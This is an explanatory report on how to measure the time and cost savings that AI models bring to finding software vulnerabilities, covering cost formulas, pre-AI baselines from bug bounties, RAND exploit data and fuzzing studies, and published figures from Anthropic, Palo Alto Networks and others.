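# How far AI tools have cut the time and cost of finding software vulnerabilities, and how to measure it

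## What does it mean to find vulnerabilities faster or more cheaply?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break a security rule, such as by reading data they should not see. People have searched for these flaws for decades by reading code and by running programs that test other programs, and AI systems now do a good part of the searching. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a progress report on a programme in which about 50 organisations searched their own software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company had held back from general release. Several of them told Anthropic that their rate of finding bugs had risen more than tenfold. That could refer to the number of suspected flaws found per week or the number of flaws repaired per dollar, and these measures can differ greatly.

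### Basic terms

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, defines vulnerabilities broadly in *Vulnerability*, as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, a page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database, defines them more narrowly, as weaknesses in the logic of software or hardware that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability when exploited. Under either definition, a bug that creates no security risk is not a vulnerability.

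An exploit is working input or code that uses a vulnerability. Building one is a separate task from finding the flaw, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against treating the two as one when judging what a model can do. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, though usage varies and CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* treats the term as ambiguous.

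A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which gives each flaw a unique identifier and links it to particular versions of the code. Many entries also have a severity score out of ten. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the current ratings as Low for scores up to 3.9, Medium for 4.0 to 6.9, High for 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical for 9.0 and above.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Before AI, it was the main way to automate the search for vulnerabilities. By 2020, Google had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser by fuzzing alone, according to *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020).

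The newer tools use a large language model, which reads text or code and writes text or code in reply. Providers charge for its use by the token, a unit of text usually shorter than a word. The model runs inside a harness, a program that feeds it code, runs tools for it, repeats attempts and filters the results. The choice of harness can greatly affect the cost. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, ran one model in two harnesses on the same ten tasks. It solved all ten for $8.58 in one harness and five for $49.34 in the other.

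### From suspicion to patch

In the spring of 2026, a flaw in curl passed through every stage that people might call "finding a bug". curl is a program and code library for moving data across networks, with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer described the case in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), on the blog daniel.haxx.se. Someone with access to Mythos, an AI model, had used it to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code. Several copies of the model read files in parallel and noted possible flaws, and a main session re-checked each one against the source code before recording it. Each one that passed became a candidate report, a suspected vulnerability that nobody outside the tool had yet confirmed.

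The document reached the maintainers on May 6 and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". The curl security team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the team judged the fourth to be an ordinary bug. For measurement, a confirmed finding is one that the software's maintainers, or another competent reviewer, have accepted as a real vulnerability, so this document contained one.

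The curl advisory *wrong STARTTLS connection reuse* (2026) describes a flaw in how curl handled connections that begin unencrypted and then switch to encryption. Curl could reuse an open connection of this kind for a new request that required different encryption settings. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity Low.

That rating is a judgement about impact, which can take much more work to establish than it did here. Proving impact means showing that an attacker could gain something, and the strongest proof is to build an exploit. After finding a batch of flaws in the Firefox browser with its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit them. Two succeeded, and only in a test environment from which the company had removed some of the browser's defences.

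The curl flaw still had to be fixed. A developer wrote a patch, the project accepted it, and users could install it when curl 8.21.0 came out on June 24. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* adds one more phase, deployment, because a released patch protects only users who install it.

The cost per finding depends on what you count. Mythos's scan of curl produced five candidate vulnerabilities, one of which was confirmed, and about twenty bugs in all, most of which had no security significance. The scan's cost per bug was therefore about a twentieth of its cost per confirmed vulnerability.

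The border between the last two categories depends on who decides and what their policies are. The curl project can assign CVEs for its own code, but it declines to when an attack would need an absurd chain of conditions, partly because every CVE creates work for security teams around the world. In December 2025 the project fixed a mistake in how it checked website certificates and decided that it didn't deserve a CVE. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which oversees the CVE catalogue. daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute* (2026) reports that MITRE sided with curl on June 24, more than six months after the fix. The flaw would therefore be included in a count of accepted repairs but not in a count of CVEs.

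### What one finding costs

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, turn these stages into a cost model. They write the total cost of a campaign as a sum of five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

C_G is the cost of generating candidate reports, and C_V is the cost of validating them, which includes reproducing each flaw and removing duplicates. C_I is the cost of assessing impact. C_R is the cost of preparing the remedy, which includes tests, a patch and an explanation for reviewers. C_T is the cost of triage, in which the recipients set priorities, review the fix and ship it.

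When a provider bills by the token, the first part is:

C_G = q × (T_in × r_in + T_out × r_out) + C_tools

The other four parts are mostly people's working time. Each is a number of items multiplied by hours per item and by an hourly wage:

C_V = N_c × h_v × w_v
C_I = N_s × h_i × w_i
C_R = N_s × h_r × w_r
C_T = N_s × h_t × w_t

The table defines the remaining symbols and gives each a value for an invented campaign. The only real values are the token prices, which are Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 as Pesoli and colleagues quote them.

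| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| q | number of runs, failed ones included | 320 |
| T_in, T_out | average tokens read and written per run | 2 million, 100,000 |
| r_in, r_out | price per token read and written | $5 and $25 per million |
| C_tools | computers, storage and other non-token costs | $0, for simplicity |
| N_c | candidate reports | 200 |
| π_s | share of candidates confirmed as vulnerabilities | 0.2 |
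| N_s | confirmed findings, N_c × π_s | 40 |
| π_e | share of confirmed findings that an attacker could exploit | 0.5 |
| h_v | hours to validate one candidate | 1 |
| h_i, h_r, h_t | hours per confirmed finding for impact, remedy and triage | 4, 3 and 2 |
| w_v, w_i, w_r, w_t | full hourly cost of the people doing each job | $150 |

Each run costs $12.50, so model use comes to $4,000. Checking 200 candidates for an hour each costs $30,000. The cost per confirmed finding is

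(C_G + C_V) / (N_c × π_s) = ($4,000 + $30,000) / 40 = $850,

although the model use comes to only $20 per candidate. Suppose now that model use becomes ten times cheaper and nothing else changes. The cost per candidate falls to $2. The cost per confirmed finding falls to $760, and a completely free model would bring it down only to $750.

Carrying the same example through to the later stages gives this:

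| What one counts | Formula | Cost each | Cost each if model use is ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate report | C_G / N_c | $20 | $2 |
| Confirmed finding | (C_G + C_V) / (N_c × π_s) | $850 | $760 |
| Finding with proof of impact | (C_G + C_V + C_I) / (N_c × π_s × π_e) | $2,900 | $2,720 |
| Accepted fix | (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s) | $1,600 | $1,510 |

Impact assessment drops out of the last row because maintainers can accept and repair a flaw without a demonstrated attack.

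The result in this example depends heavily on the assumed cost of checking. An hour at $150 lies inside the ranges that Pesoli and colleagues use in their rough calculation for Firefox, and a confirmed share of one fifth is close to the share they derive. But some flaws are much quicker to check. For example, a fuzzer produces an input that crashes the program, and a machine can replay it in seconds. If automatic tests cut the checking time from an hour to six minutes, the cost per confirmed finding would drop from $850 to $175, even if the model's price stayed the same. If the model's cost also fell tenfold, each confirmed finding would cost $85. A better hit rate would also lower the original $850, to $425 if 80 of the 200 candidates were real flaws. An AI tool can therefore make findings much cheaper even at a high price per token, if it saves its users enough checking.

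The choice of measure can change which tool looks cheapest. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reports a benchmark that carries the name of the security company Snyk and includes Snyk's own scanner. It divides each tool's time, money and reported findings by the number of known vulnerabilities the tool matched. Snyk's scanner, which uses fixed rules, is the fastest at 5 seconds per match, against 107 to 942 seconds for a group of AI configurations. Among the tools with a known dollar cost, the cheapest is OpenAI's Codex Security with the small model GPT-5.6 Luna, at $0.47 per match, followed by Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 5 at $0.54. But the Codex Security configurations reported at least 4.8 findings for every match, and the Claude Code configurations at most 1.34. If someone spent one minute reading each finding, at a hypothetical wage of $150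 an hour, the reading would add at least $12 per match for Codex Security and at most $3.35 for Claude Code, a far larger difference than the seven cents between the tools' own costs. Some of the unmatched findings may be real flaws missing from the benchmark's list, and each figure comes from a single run, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

Token prices vary more than most other terms in the cost model. *SecProbe* (2026) prices GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. At those rates, the hypothetical $12.50 run would cost $0.52. But Luna might not find the same flaws in the same number of runs, and q has to include every run that found nothing. The single run that uncovered a much-publicised flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50, but that figure is a poor guide to the cost of finding the flaw because it leaves out the unsuccessful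 runs.

This accounting easily omits two kinds of expense. One is the engineering of the harness, which has no separate term in the equations. The other is any checking the finder leaves to someone else. CERT/CC's table of roles assigns validation to the vendor and the coordinator, not the finder. In the Firefox campaign, Anthropic's researchers checked the first flaws themselves, until Mozilla, which makes Firefox, encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each item. Mozilla's engineers could handle the load, but the change moved part of C_V from Anthropic's books to Mozilla's. A finder that counts only its own spending will report a low cost per finding when unpaid volunteers do the checking.

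### Three kinds of time

"Faster" is at least as ambiguous as "cheaper", because a search takes calendar time, machine running time and human working hours, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others.

The first Firefox flaw that Claude found took machine time, human time and calendar time. Claude reported it after twenty minutes of exploration, which is machine time. One Anthropic researcher then reproduced it on a separate system, and two colleagues confirmed it. Anthropic does not say how many hours they spent, but by the time they had validated and submitted the flaw, Claude had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. The calendar time was longer still, because Mozilla's engineers did their own validation and, according to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, landed the fixes ahead of Firefox 148.

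The patch for the curl flaw was released 49 days after the flaw was reported. Finding and confirming the flaw accounted for very little of that delay. The curl developers fix minor vulnerabilities as soon as they can, but most users get the fix only with the next scheduled release. A scan ten times as fast would have gotten it to them sooner only if it had found the flaw in time for an earlier release.

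Running searches in parallel saves time but not money. Ten machines working for one hour use as many machine-hours as one machine working for ten, and the owner pays for machine-hours. Böhme and Falk studied this for fuzzing, using more than four years of processor time on almost three hundred programs. With twice as many machines, fuzzing found the same bugs in half the time. They assumed no coordination overhead, so in practice the faster search would cost somewhat more. Likewise, when a model is billed by the token, the 320 runs of the invented campaign cost $4,000 whether they take a month or an afternoon. The 200 hours of checking cost $30,000 whether one person does them in five weeks or five people do them in one.

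Lu and Chen's measurements show that time can fall sharply without a similar fall in cost. They gave the coding agent Codex an add-on called Revelio, which lists likely flaws for the agent to pursue. Total running time over ten tasks fell from 13,005 seconds to 2,989, making the work more than four times as fast, while the total cost rose from $21.43 to $24.75. The agent also solved all ten tasks, up from eight, so the cost per solved task fell about 8 percent, from $2.68 to $2.48. These figures again come from one run per task.

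Some published comparisons mix units. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company Palo Alto Networks that frontier models needed less than three weeks to do penetration testing (authorised trial attacks) that would otherwise take a year's effort. The year is an amount of human effort and the three weeks are calendar time, so dividing 52 weeks by three does not show that the models cut labour or cost by a factor of seventeen. Calculating those savings also requires knowing how many people worked during those weeks and what the models cost.

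### The reduction factor

The reduction factor is the old cost or time divided by the new one, for the same result on comparable software. In the invented campaign, making the model ten times cheaper reduces the cost per candidate report by a factor of 10, but the cost per confirmed finding by a factor of only about 1.1. A reduction factor therefore needs to be reported with the measure it applies to, such as dollars per confirmed finding or human hours per accepted fix.

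The claim from Project Glasswing differs because it concerns a rate. The number of findings per month equals monthly spending divided by the cost per finding, so a tenfold rise may mean that each finding costs a tenth as much, that the organisation spends ten times as much, or some mixture of the two. Epoch AI raises the possibility that higher spending may account for the increase in findings across the whole programme, which came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. It concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery on a fixed budget remains unclear. The partners' statements are good evidence that they found more vulnerabilities, but without figures for their spending, we cannot tell whether the cost per finding fell, or by how much.

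Even when the spending is known, the comparison has to hold several other things fixed, most obviously the software. Flaws are easier to find in a program that nobody has examined closely than in a browser that has been tested for decades. The starting point also matters, because searching a whole code base is harder than starting beside a known flaw. Pesoli and colleagues make this point about tests in which a model finds a vulnerability again after someone has pointed it to the right component. Such tests are useful for catching regressions, but they skip much of the search that a real campaign has to pay for.

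Cost comparisons should also count bugs of the same severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, one of the Glasswing partners, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were of high or critical severity, so its cost per severe bug was five times its cost per bug. At that ratio, comparing an older tool's cost per severe bug with a new tool's cost per bug of any severity would overstate the new tool's cost advantage by a factor of five.

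The answer can also depend on the standard of proof, even within one experiment. Lu and Chen scored each attempt under two rules. The looser rule required only that the input crash the vulnerable version of a program. The stricter rule also required that the same input not crash the repaired version, which ties the crash to the flaw that the repair removed. Codex without add-ons passed eight of ten tasks under the looser rule and five under the stricter one, so its cost per success was $2.68 or $4.29. In real projects, the standard can also change over time. After a later AI scan brought curl 45 reports, the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as plain bugs, and daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says that the project now dismisses far-fetched cases more readily than it used to. Part of any fall in curl's confirmation rate would reflect that stricter policy.

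The hardest condition to meet is the amount already found, because each search changes what is left for the next one to find. Böhme and Falk found that each additional vulnerability within a fixed time required exponentially more machines. If each new flaw doubles the number of machines needed, finding five more takes 32 times as many. Their result concerns fuzzers, and AI agents, which reason about code, may not follow the same curve, but further flaws do seem to get harder for them to find too. Before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had prompted between two and three hundred fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and the lead developer notes that those earlier tools "had many more and easier bugs to find". Comparing findings per dollar would therefore favour the older tools. A comparison favours the new tool when it gets the first thorough look at neglected code and its results are compared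 with those of human experts on software that others had searched for years.

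## What did finding a vulnerability cost before AI agents?

Calculating how much AI tools have cut the cost of finding a vulnerability requires knowing the earlier cost, and no single study gives that figure. The closest attempts appeared between 2013 and 2020, and they reflect older software, older wages and tools that predate AI agents. Their figures differ by more than a factor of ten, so the choice of baseline can affect the calculated reduction as much as the new tool's performance does.

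### What browser makers paid

Bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, provide the clearest financial record. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined about three years of payments for flaws in Google's Chrome browser and Mozilla's Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, an average of $1,158, and Mozilla had paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties of $3,000 each. The averages differ partly because Mozilla paid a flat rate, while Google paid $500 or $1,000 for most flaws and up to $10,000 for a few.

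The researchers then compared the programmes with hiring. They assumed that a developer on a browser security team earned $100,000 a year and cost the company another 50% in overhead, or around $500 a day in total. The Chrome programme cost $485 a day and the Firefox programme $658. Each cost about as much as one employee but found more flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*, Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable releases of Chrome, while its most productive internal researcher found 263. Network Computing's *Bug Bounty Programs Beat Internal Researchers* gives the equivalent figures for Mozilla as 148 and 48.

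We can also use these numbers to estimate a rough cost per flaw for employees. Three years at $150,000 a year is $450,000, which comes to $1,711 per flaw for Google's top researcher and $9,375 for Mozilla's, if they did nothing else in that time. Less productive colleagues would have cost more per flaw. According to Network Computing, the study estimated that bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring. The tenfold gains that Project Glasswing's partners report would fall within that range, which comes from a comparison that didn't involve AI.

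A bounty is the price paid for a flaw, however, and finding the flaw may have cost much more. Pesoli and colleagues point out that production cost limits supply, but that the price also depends on factors such as scarcity and how useful the flaw is to the buyer. Bounty hunters aren't paid for the weeks in which they find nothing. Of 82 outsiders who reported Chrome flaws, only three earned more than $80,000 over the three years, and Finifter and colleagues found that the typical recipient in either programme had received only one reward. The totals also leave out the wages of the staff who checked the reports.

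*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found significant differences between the vulnerabilities that external hunters reported and those that internal teams reported. Bounties accounted for only about a quarter of the flaws that the two browsers' developers patched and announced, so the average bounty is weak evidence of what it took to find the rest.

### What exploit developers spent

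Finding a flaw good enough to build an attack on is harder than finding one that earns a $500 reward. The research organisation RAND obtained records from a group it calls BUSBY, which found the harder kind for a living. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analysed more than 200 of the group's zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016.

The study mostly measures how long exploits took to develop, because its records don't show when the search for each flaw began. The median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days, and 71 percent of the exploits took a month or less. The slowest took 955 days. These figures are calendar time, and developers sometimes set a flaw aside for months before returning to it.

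To fill in the missing search time, Ablon and Bogart interviewed six teams, companies and individuals. One company said that it spent about a month on average and very rarely more than two. Another estimated two to three weeks. The researchers settled on a month, and priced the labour at a salary of $150,000 plus 40 percent overhead:

Daily cost: $150,000 × 1.4 / 261 working days = $805
Search: 21.45 working days × $805 = about $17,300
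Exploit: 15.73 working days × $805 = about $12,700

The published estimate totals $29,915 per exploit. An AI tool that only finds flaws should be compared with the $17,300 search cost. In the interviews, search times ranged from two weeks to three months, or roughly $8,000 to $52,500 at the same rate.

Ablon and Bogart warn that their estimate leaves out failed attempts. Their staffing data allow a crude check. BUSBY had 21 exploit developers, with recorded careers averaging 3.85 years, or about 81 years of work in total. At $210,000 a year including overhead, that is $17 million for a little over 200 exploits, or around $85,000 each, nearly three times the estimate built from interviews. This figure includes failed searches, but also any other work the developers did, and the group withheld some exploits for secrecy.

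The study is better known for its findings on what happened after discovery. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit and its underlying flaws stayed publicly unknown for 6.9 years on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the group's stock in a typical year, and 40 percent over the full 14 years.

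Many of these flaws were in widely used products such as Windows and Linux, which other people were also searching. A flaw that lasts seven years in such a product has probably done so despite a lot of unrecorded searching. The low overlap also makes it harder to define "the same result" when calculating a reduction factor, since two competent searchers with equal budgets may find different flaws. Some of the low overlap may arise because people who build private exploits may look in different places from those who report flaws publicly.

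### Why fuzzing gets more expensive

Fuzzing shifts much of the cost from people to machines, and that cost rises as the easy flaws run out. Böhme and Falk found that using more machines finds the same flaws proportionally sooner, but each further flaw takes exponentially more machines. They compare this to collecting baseball cards, where each new card is harder to find than the last.

Their mathematical model treats each input as a ball that someone draws at random from an urn and then puts back, with each flaw as a colour. If p_i is the chance that one input triggers flaw i, the expected number of different flaws after n inputs is

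S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose one input in a million triggers a program's most exposed flaw, one in ten million triggers the next, and so on by factors of ten. Suppose also that a machine tries ten million inputs a day and costs $10 a day to run.

| Machines | Flaws expected in one day | Cost of the day | Cost of the additional flaw | Time to match one machine's day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | $10 | – | 24 hours |
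| 10 | 2.7 | $100 | $90 | 2.4 hours |
| 100 | 3.7 | $1,000 | $900 | 14 minutes |

Ten machines can repeat the first machine's work in 2.4 hours for the same $10. If they run for the whole day, they find one more flaw for an extra $90, and the one after that costs another $900. The factor of ten comes from the invented spacing of the flaws and will differ in real programs. Böhme and Falk tested this by running fuzzers on ordinary servers and rescaling the recorded times to simulate larger fleets. By that calculation, 512 machines would take under a minute to expose a set of known flaws that takes one machine five hours and forty minutes.

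The baseline cost of finding a vulnerability by fuzzing depends on how far the search had already gone, because the next flaw can cost far more to find than the average flaw found so far.

The largest public example is OSS-Fuzz, a service Google launched in 2016 to fuzz open-source projects continuously. SecurityWeek reported that in its first five months, OSS-Fuzz took in 47 projects, ran ten trillion test inputs a day, and found more than 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. In *OSS-Fuzz initial impressions*, Gaynor estimated that one small library received about 30 days of processor time in less than a day.

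The cost of machine time is harder to estimate. Böhme and Falk report that Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in open-source projects. If the machines ran for three years and the bug counts cover the same period, each bug took about 1,000 machine-days. At a hypothetical $1 per machine-day, that is about $1,000 per bug, or $4,000 per potential vulnerability if a quarter of the bugs were potential vulnerabilities, as in the early OSS-Fuzz figures.

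People also have to write the code that connects a fuzzer to each project. Google offered $1,000 to $20,000 per project to offset the cost of that work, and SecurityWeek later reported payments of more than $600,000 to over 65 contributors, or roughly $9,000 each. Most of this is a one-time cost, and the fuzzer can keep finding bugs for years, so the setup cost per bug falls as it finds more.

### The searches that found nothing

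People's searches for vulnerabilities rarely leave a record unless they succeed. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that they typically spent between a week and a month on a product, then set it aside or passed it to a colleague for a fresh look. They usually shelved it after two or three rounds. One group had been looking at a single product for 18 months. At RAND's rate, one person working full-time for that long would have cost $315,000.

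If failed searches cost as much as successful ones, the cost per finding is the cost of one search divided by the share of searches that succeed. At $17,300 a search, a finding costs $34,600 if half of them succeed and $86,500 if one in five does. Nobody has published a good estimate of the success rate.

Clients pay for professional code audits and penetration tests whether or not anything turns up, so dividing the fee by the number of confirmed flaws gives a cost per finding. Reliable figures for both are rarely published together. RAND's interviews offer a partial substitute. Two to three weeks of auditing costs $8,000 to $12,000 in labour, before an outside firm adds its margin. Finding an exploitable flaw in the kernel, the core of an operating system, can often take three or four weeks, or $12,000 to $16,000.

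One experiment did fix the amount of human time in advance. For *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues divided twelve people from US Cyber Command into two teams of six in November 2019. Each team spent four days on two difficult programs from OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, and four days on any of about 1,000 other OpenWrt packages, where the researchers encouraged them to give up quickly and move on. The researchers then ran each of the teams' fuzzing set-ups three times.

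The two difficult programs yielded between 2 and 4 distinct crashes per run, and the wider search yielded between 23 and 49. On average, each crash took about 7 person-days in the difficult programs and 0.6 in the wider search, an elevenfold difference with the same people and tools. The absolute numbers would not apply to expert work, because many participants were beginners and the crashes were in a four-year-old version of the software and were not confirmed vulnerabilities. But the numbers include the days that produced nothing, which almost no other figures do.

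### Choosing a baseline

The cost of finding a flaw depends on the kind of flaw as well as the software. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, describe two flaws they found with AI agents. One had been in the Linux kernel for more than four years, although Google fuzzed the kernel continuously and developers reviewed the code several times. It appeared only when two operations overlapped within a very short interval, and near misses produced no signal that could steer a fuzzer towards it. The other was a reversed size check in the kernel that Apple's devices use. Bajaj and colleagues call it trivial to spot for someone reading the code who knows what to look for, but much harder to find by fuzzing. For either flaw, the cost of fuzzing would be a poor guide to the cost of a human search.

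The baseline cost of finding a vulnerability also changes as people search. In 2013 Google raised its top reward for some serious bugs to $7,500, explaining that new ones had become harder to find.

The table compares one new tool, at an assumed cost of $850 per confirmed finding, with several baselines. The $850 figure comes from the invented campaign in the previous section.

| Baseline | Old cost | Apparent reduction factor | Main problem |
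|---|---|---|---|
| Average Chrome bounty | $1,158 | 1.4 | Omits the hunters' unpaid searches |
| Firefox bounty | $3,000 | 3.5 | Omits the hunters' unpaid searches |
| Mozilla's most productive employee | $9,375 | 11 | Assumes three years of full-time searching |
| RAND interviews, search only | $17,300 | 20 | Omits failed searches |
| RAND staffing records | $85,000 | 100 | Includes building the exploit |

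The new tool is the same in every row. Without the last row, which includes work the tool has not done, the factor still ranges from 1.4 to 20. Adjusting for inflation would raise all the old costs, and the bounties most.

For ordinary browser flaws, a careful comparison could use $1,000 to $10,000 per finding. For exploitable flaws in well-defended products, $8,000 to $52,500 is more suitable, plus an allowance for failed searches. Neglected code needs a much lower figure, perhaps a tenth of the cost for hard targets if the OpenWrt result generalizes. Current bounty payouts and exploit-broker prices can update these ranges, but they reflect what buyers pay rather than what the search costs. The better baseline is what a skilled person with current fuzzers would spend on the same software today, including the cost of days when they find nothing.

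## What do AI developers and their partners report about cost and time?

Most of the very low published costs for finding vulnerabilities come from companies that build or sell AI security tools. Few of these companies report both the cost of a search and the number of flaws it found, which are both needed to calculate a cost per finding. The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which in April 2026 described its searches of two heavily tested open-source programs.

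### Anthropic's searches of OpenBSD and FFmpeg

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes several weeks of work by a small team at Anthropic. In the team's simple harness, Claude first ranked each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, while one that processed raw data from the internet could get a 5. The team then gave each file to a separate agent, starting with the highest-ranked files.

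Each agent received a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability and worked in an isolated container that held the program and its source code. It read the code, ran the program to test suspected bugs, and reported either a bug, with an input that demonstrated it, or that it had found nothing. Another Mythos agent then read each report and judged whether the bug was real and interesting, which filtered out valid bugs that would affect almost nobody.

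This design saves money. The ranking directs spending towards promising files, and giving agents different files makes them less likely to report the same bug hundreds of times. The final agent uses more tokens but leaves people less to read.

The team ran the harness about 1,000 times on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total, or less than $20 per run on average. The runs produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and the run that found it cost under $50.

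Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, cost roughly $10,000. If "several hundred" means 300 to 900, each run cost about $11 to $33, similar to the OpenBSD average. Carlini and colleagues mention flaws in the code for several video formats but give no total, so we can't calculate a cost per finding. Three of the flaws had fixes in FFmpeg 8.1 by the time they wrote. Dividing the cost of the runs by three gives about $3,300 per fixed flaw, but many more flaws were still going through disclosure.

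The team concentrated on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for its data, partly because the tool AddressSanitizer can detect them automatically when the program runs. A mistake in a program's permission rules often produces no automatic signal, so the costs for OpenBSD and FFmpeg may not apply to such mistakes.

### Which OpenBSD figure is the cost of a vulnerability?

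People have quoted at least three prices for the OpenBSD result, and they answer different questions.

| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Under $50 | What did the one run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost? |
| Under $20,000 | What did all the runs on OpenBSD cost? |
| $417 to $833 | What was the average model cost per reported finding, if there were 24 to 48 findings? |

Pesoli and colleagues calculated the range in the last row by interpreting "several dozen" as 24 to 48 and dividing $20,000 by each number. The search cost less than $20,000, so the true average for any given count is below their figure. But their figure is an upper bound only on the model cost per reported finding. If half the reports were duplicates or harmless bugs, the model cost per real vulnerability would be twice as high, up to $1,667, and checking the reports would add more.

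The $50 figure covers only the run that found the flaw. The team couldn't know in advance which of the thousand runs that would be, so it had to pay for all of them. As with searches by people, the expected spending up to the first success is the cost of one run divided by its chance of finding the flaw. With an average cost of $20 and one success in 1,000 runs, this gives $20,000. But a single success is weak evidence about that chance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about one success in 180 runs to one in 39,500, which puts the expected cost between $3,600 and $790,000.

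This calculation treats the runs as interchangeable, but each agent concentrated on a different file. If an agent assigned to the right file finds the flaw half the time, at $50 a run, someone who already knew which file to check would expect to spend $100. Anyone else would also have to pay for runs on the other files. The $50 figure is therefore closer to the cost of finding the flaw again with a good hint than to the cost of discovering it.

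How much of the $20,000 to attribute to the 27-year-old flaw depends on whether the other findings were useful. A developer who wants to fix every vulnerability in OpenBSD should divide the cost among all the confirmed findings. Someone interested only in flaws as serious as the 27-year-old one would have paid up to $20,000 for it.

The same problem arises when a company chooses which searches to describe. Anthropic's team reported thousands more suspected vulnerabilities in other software, but gave total search costs only for OpenBSD and FFmpeg. If five searches had cost $20,000 each and only one had turned up a flaw this serious, finding it would have cost $100,000. There's no evidence that the other searches went badly, but a total for all of them would be much more informative than two selected examples.

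### A year of penetration testing in three weeks

Palo Alto Networks made the most striking claim about time. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), published on April 17, frontier models did the equivalent of "a full year's worth of penetration testing effort" in less than three weeks. Over a 52-week year, that is the factor of about 17 in calendar time that came up earlier. The saving in labour also depends on how many people worked in each period:

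Labour reduction factor = (52 × testers in the ordinary year) / (3 × people in the three weeks)

The company gave neither number. It said that "hundreds of our best security engineers" had been assessing the models, but not how many of them took part in this comparison. The table uses invented team sizes to show how much the answer depends on staffing.

| Testers in the ordinary year | People in the three weeks | Labour reduction factor |
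|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 10 | 50 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.9 |

In the last case, the work finishes 17 times sooner but takes more labour. Even in the first case, the effect on cost is unknown because the company did not publish what it spent on the models.

It is also unclear whether equal work meant finding the same number of flaws, finding equally serious ones, or covering the same products. Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* (2026), published on May 7, reworded the claim to say that three weeks of "model-assisted analysis" had matched a year of manual testing "with broader coverage". The new wording suggests that people did some of the work in both periods and that the two efforts differed in what they covered.

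In its May update of the *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), the company says it began testing Mythos on April 7, ten days before it first made the claim. If the work took nearly three weeks, some of it must have used other models.

The May update also reports that Palo Alto Networks published 26 CVEs covering 75 separate issues after its first full scan of more than 130 products. That is more than five times the usual monthly count of fewer than five CVEs. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) instead compares the 75 issues with a usual 5 to 10 vulnerabilities a month, which gives a factor of 7.5 to 15. A commentator's post, flyingpenguin's *Palo Alto Defenders Guide Refutes Mythos Claim*, counts only 23 CVE entries in the company's advisory feed for the day of publication.

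Each of these ratios probably overstates the lasting change. A first scan can find flaws that have accumulated over many years, whereas an ordinary month's disclosures are mostly flaws people have found since the previous month. The company also credited the models with most of the findings, not all of them. The figures support a large one-off increase in disclosures, but they don't confirm the factor of 17 or show what the additional findings cost.

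### Other campaigns with a price and a count

Reports on two other campaigns give both the cost and the number of findings. The first campaign searched plugins for WordPress, the website-building software. According to Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality*, researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security found more than 300 critical vulnerabilities in 72 hours of scanning. They checked each vulnerability by hand. Steven Yu, one of the researchers, put the average cost at about $20 per vulnerability.

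That implies a total of at least $6,000. The researchers' log records about 222 million tokens across 95 tasks, or up to 740,000 tokens per vulnerability. At the Claude Opus 4.6 prices used earlier, 740,000 tokens would cost $3.70 if the model only read them and $18.50 if it wrote them all. Agents usually read far more than they write, so the $20 probably covers other expenses, a more expensive model or tokens missing from the log.

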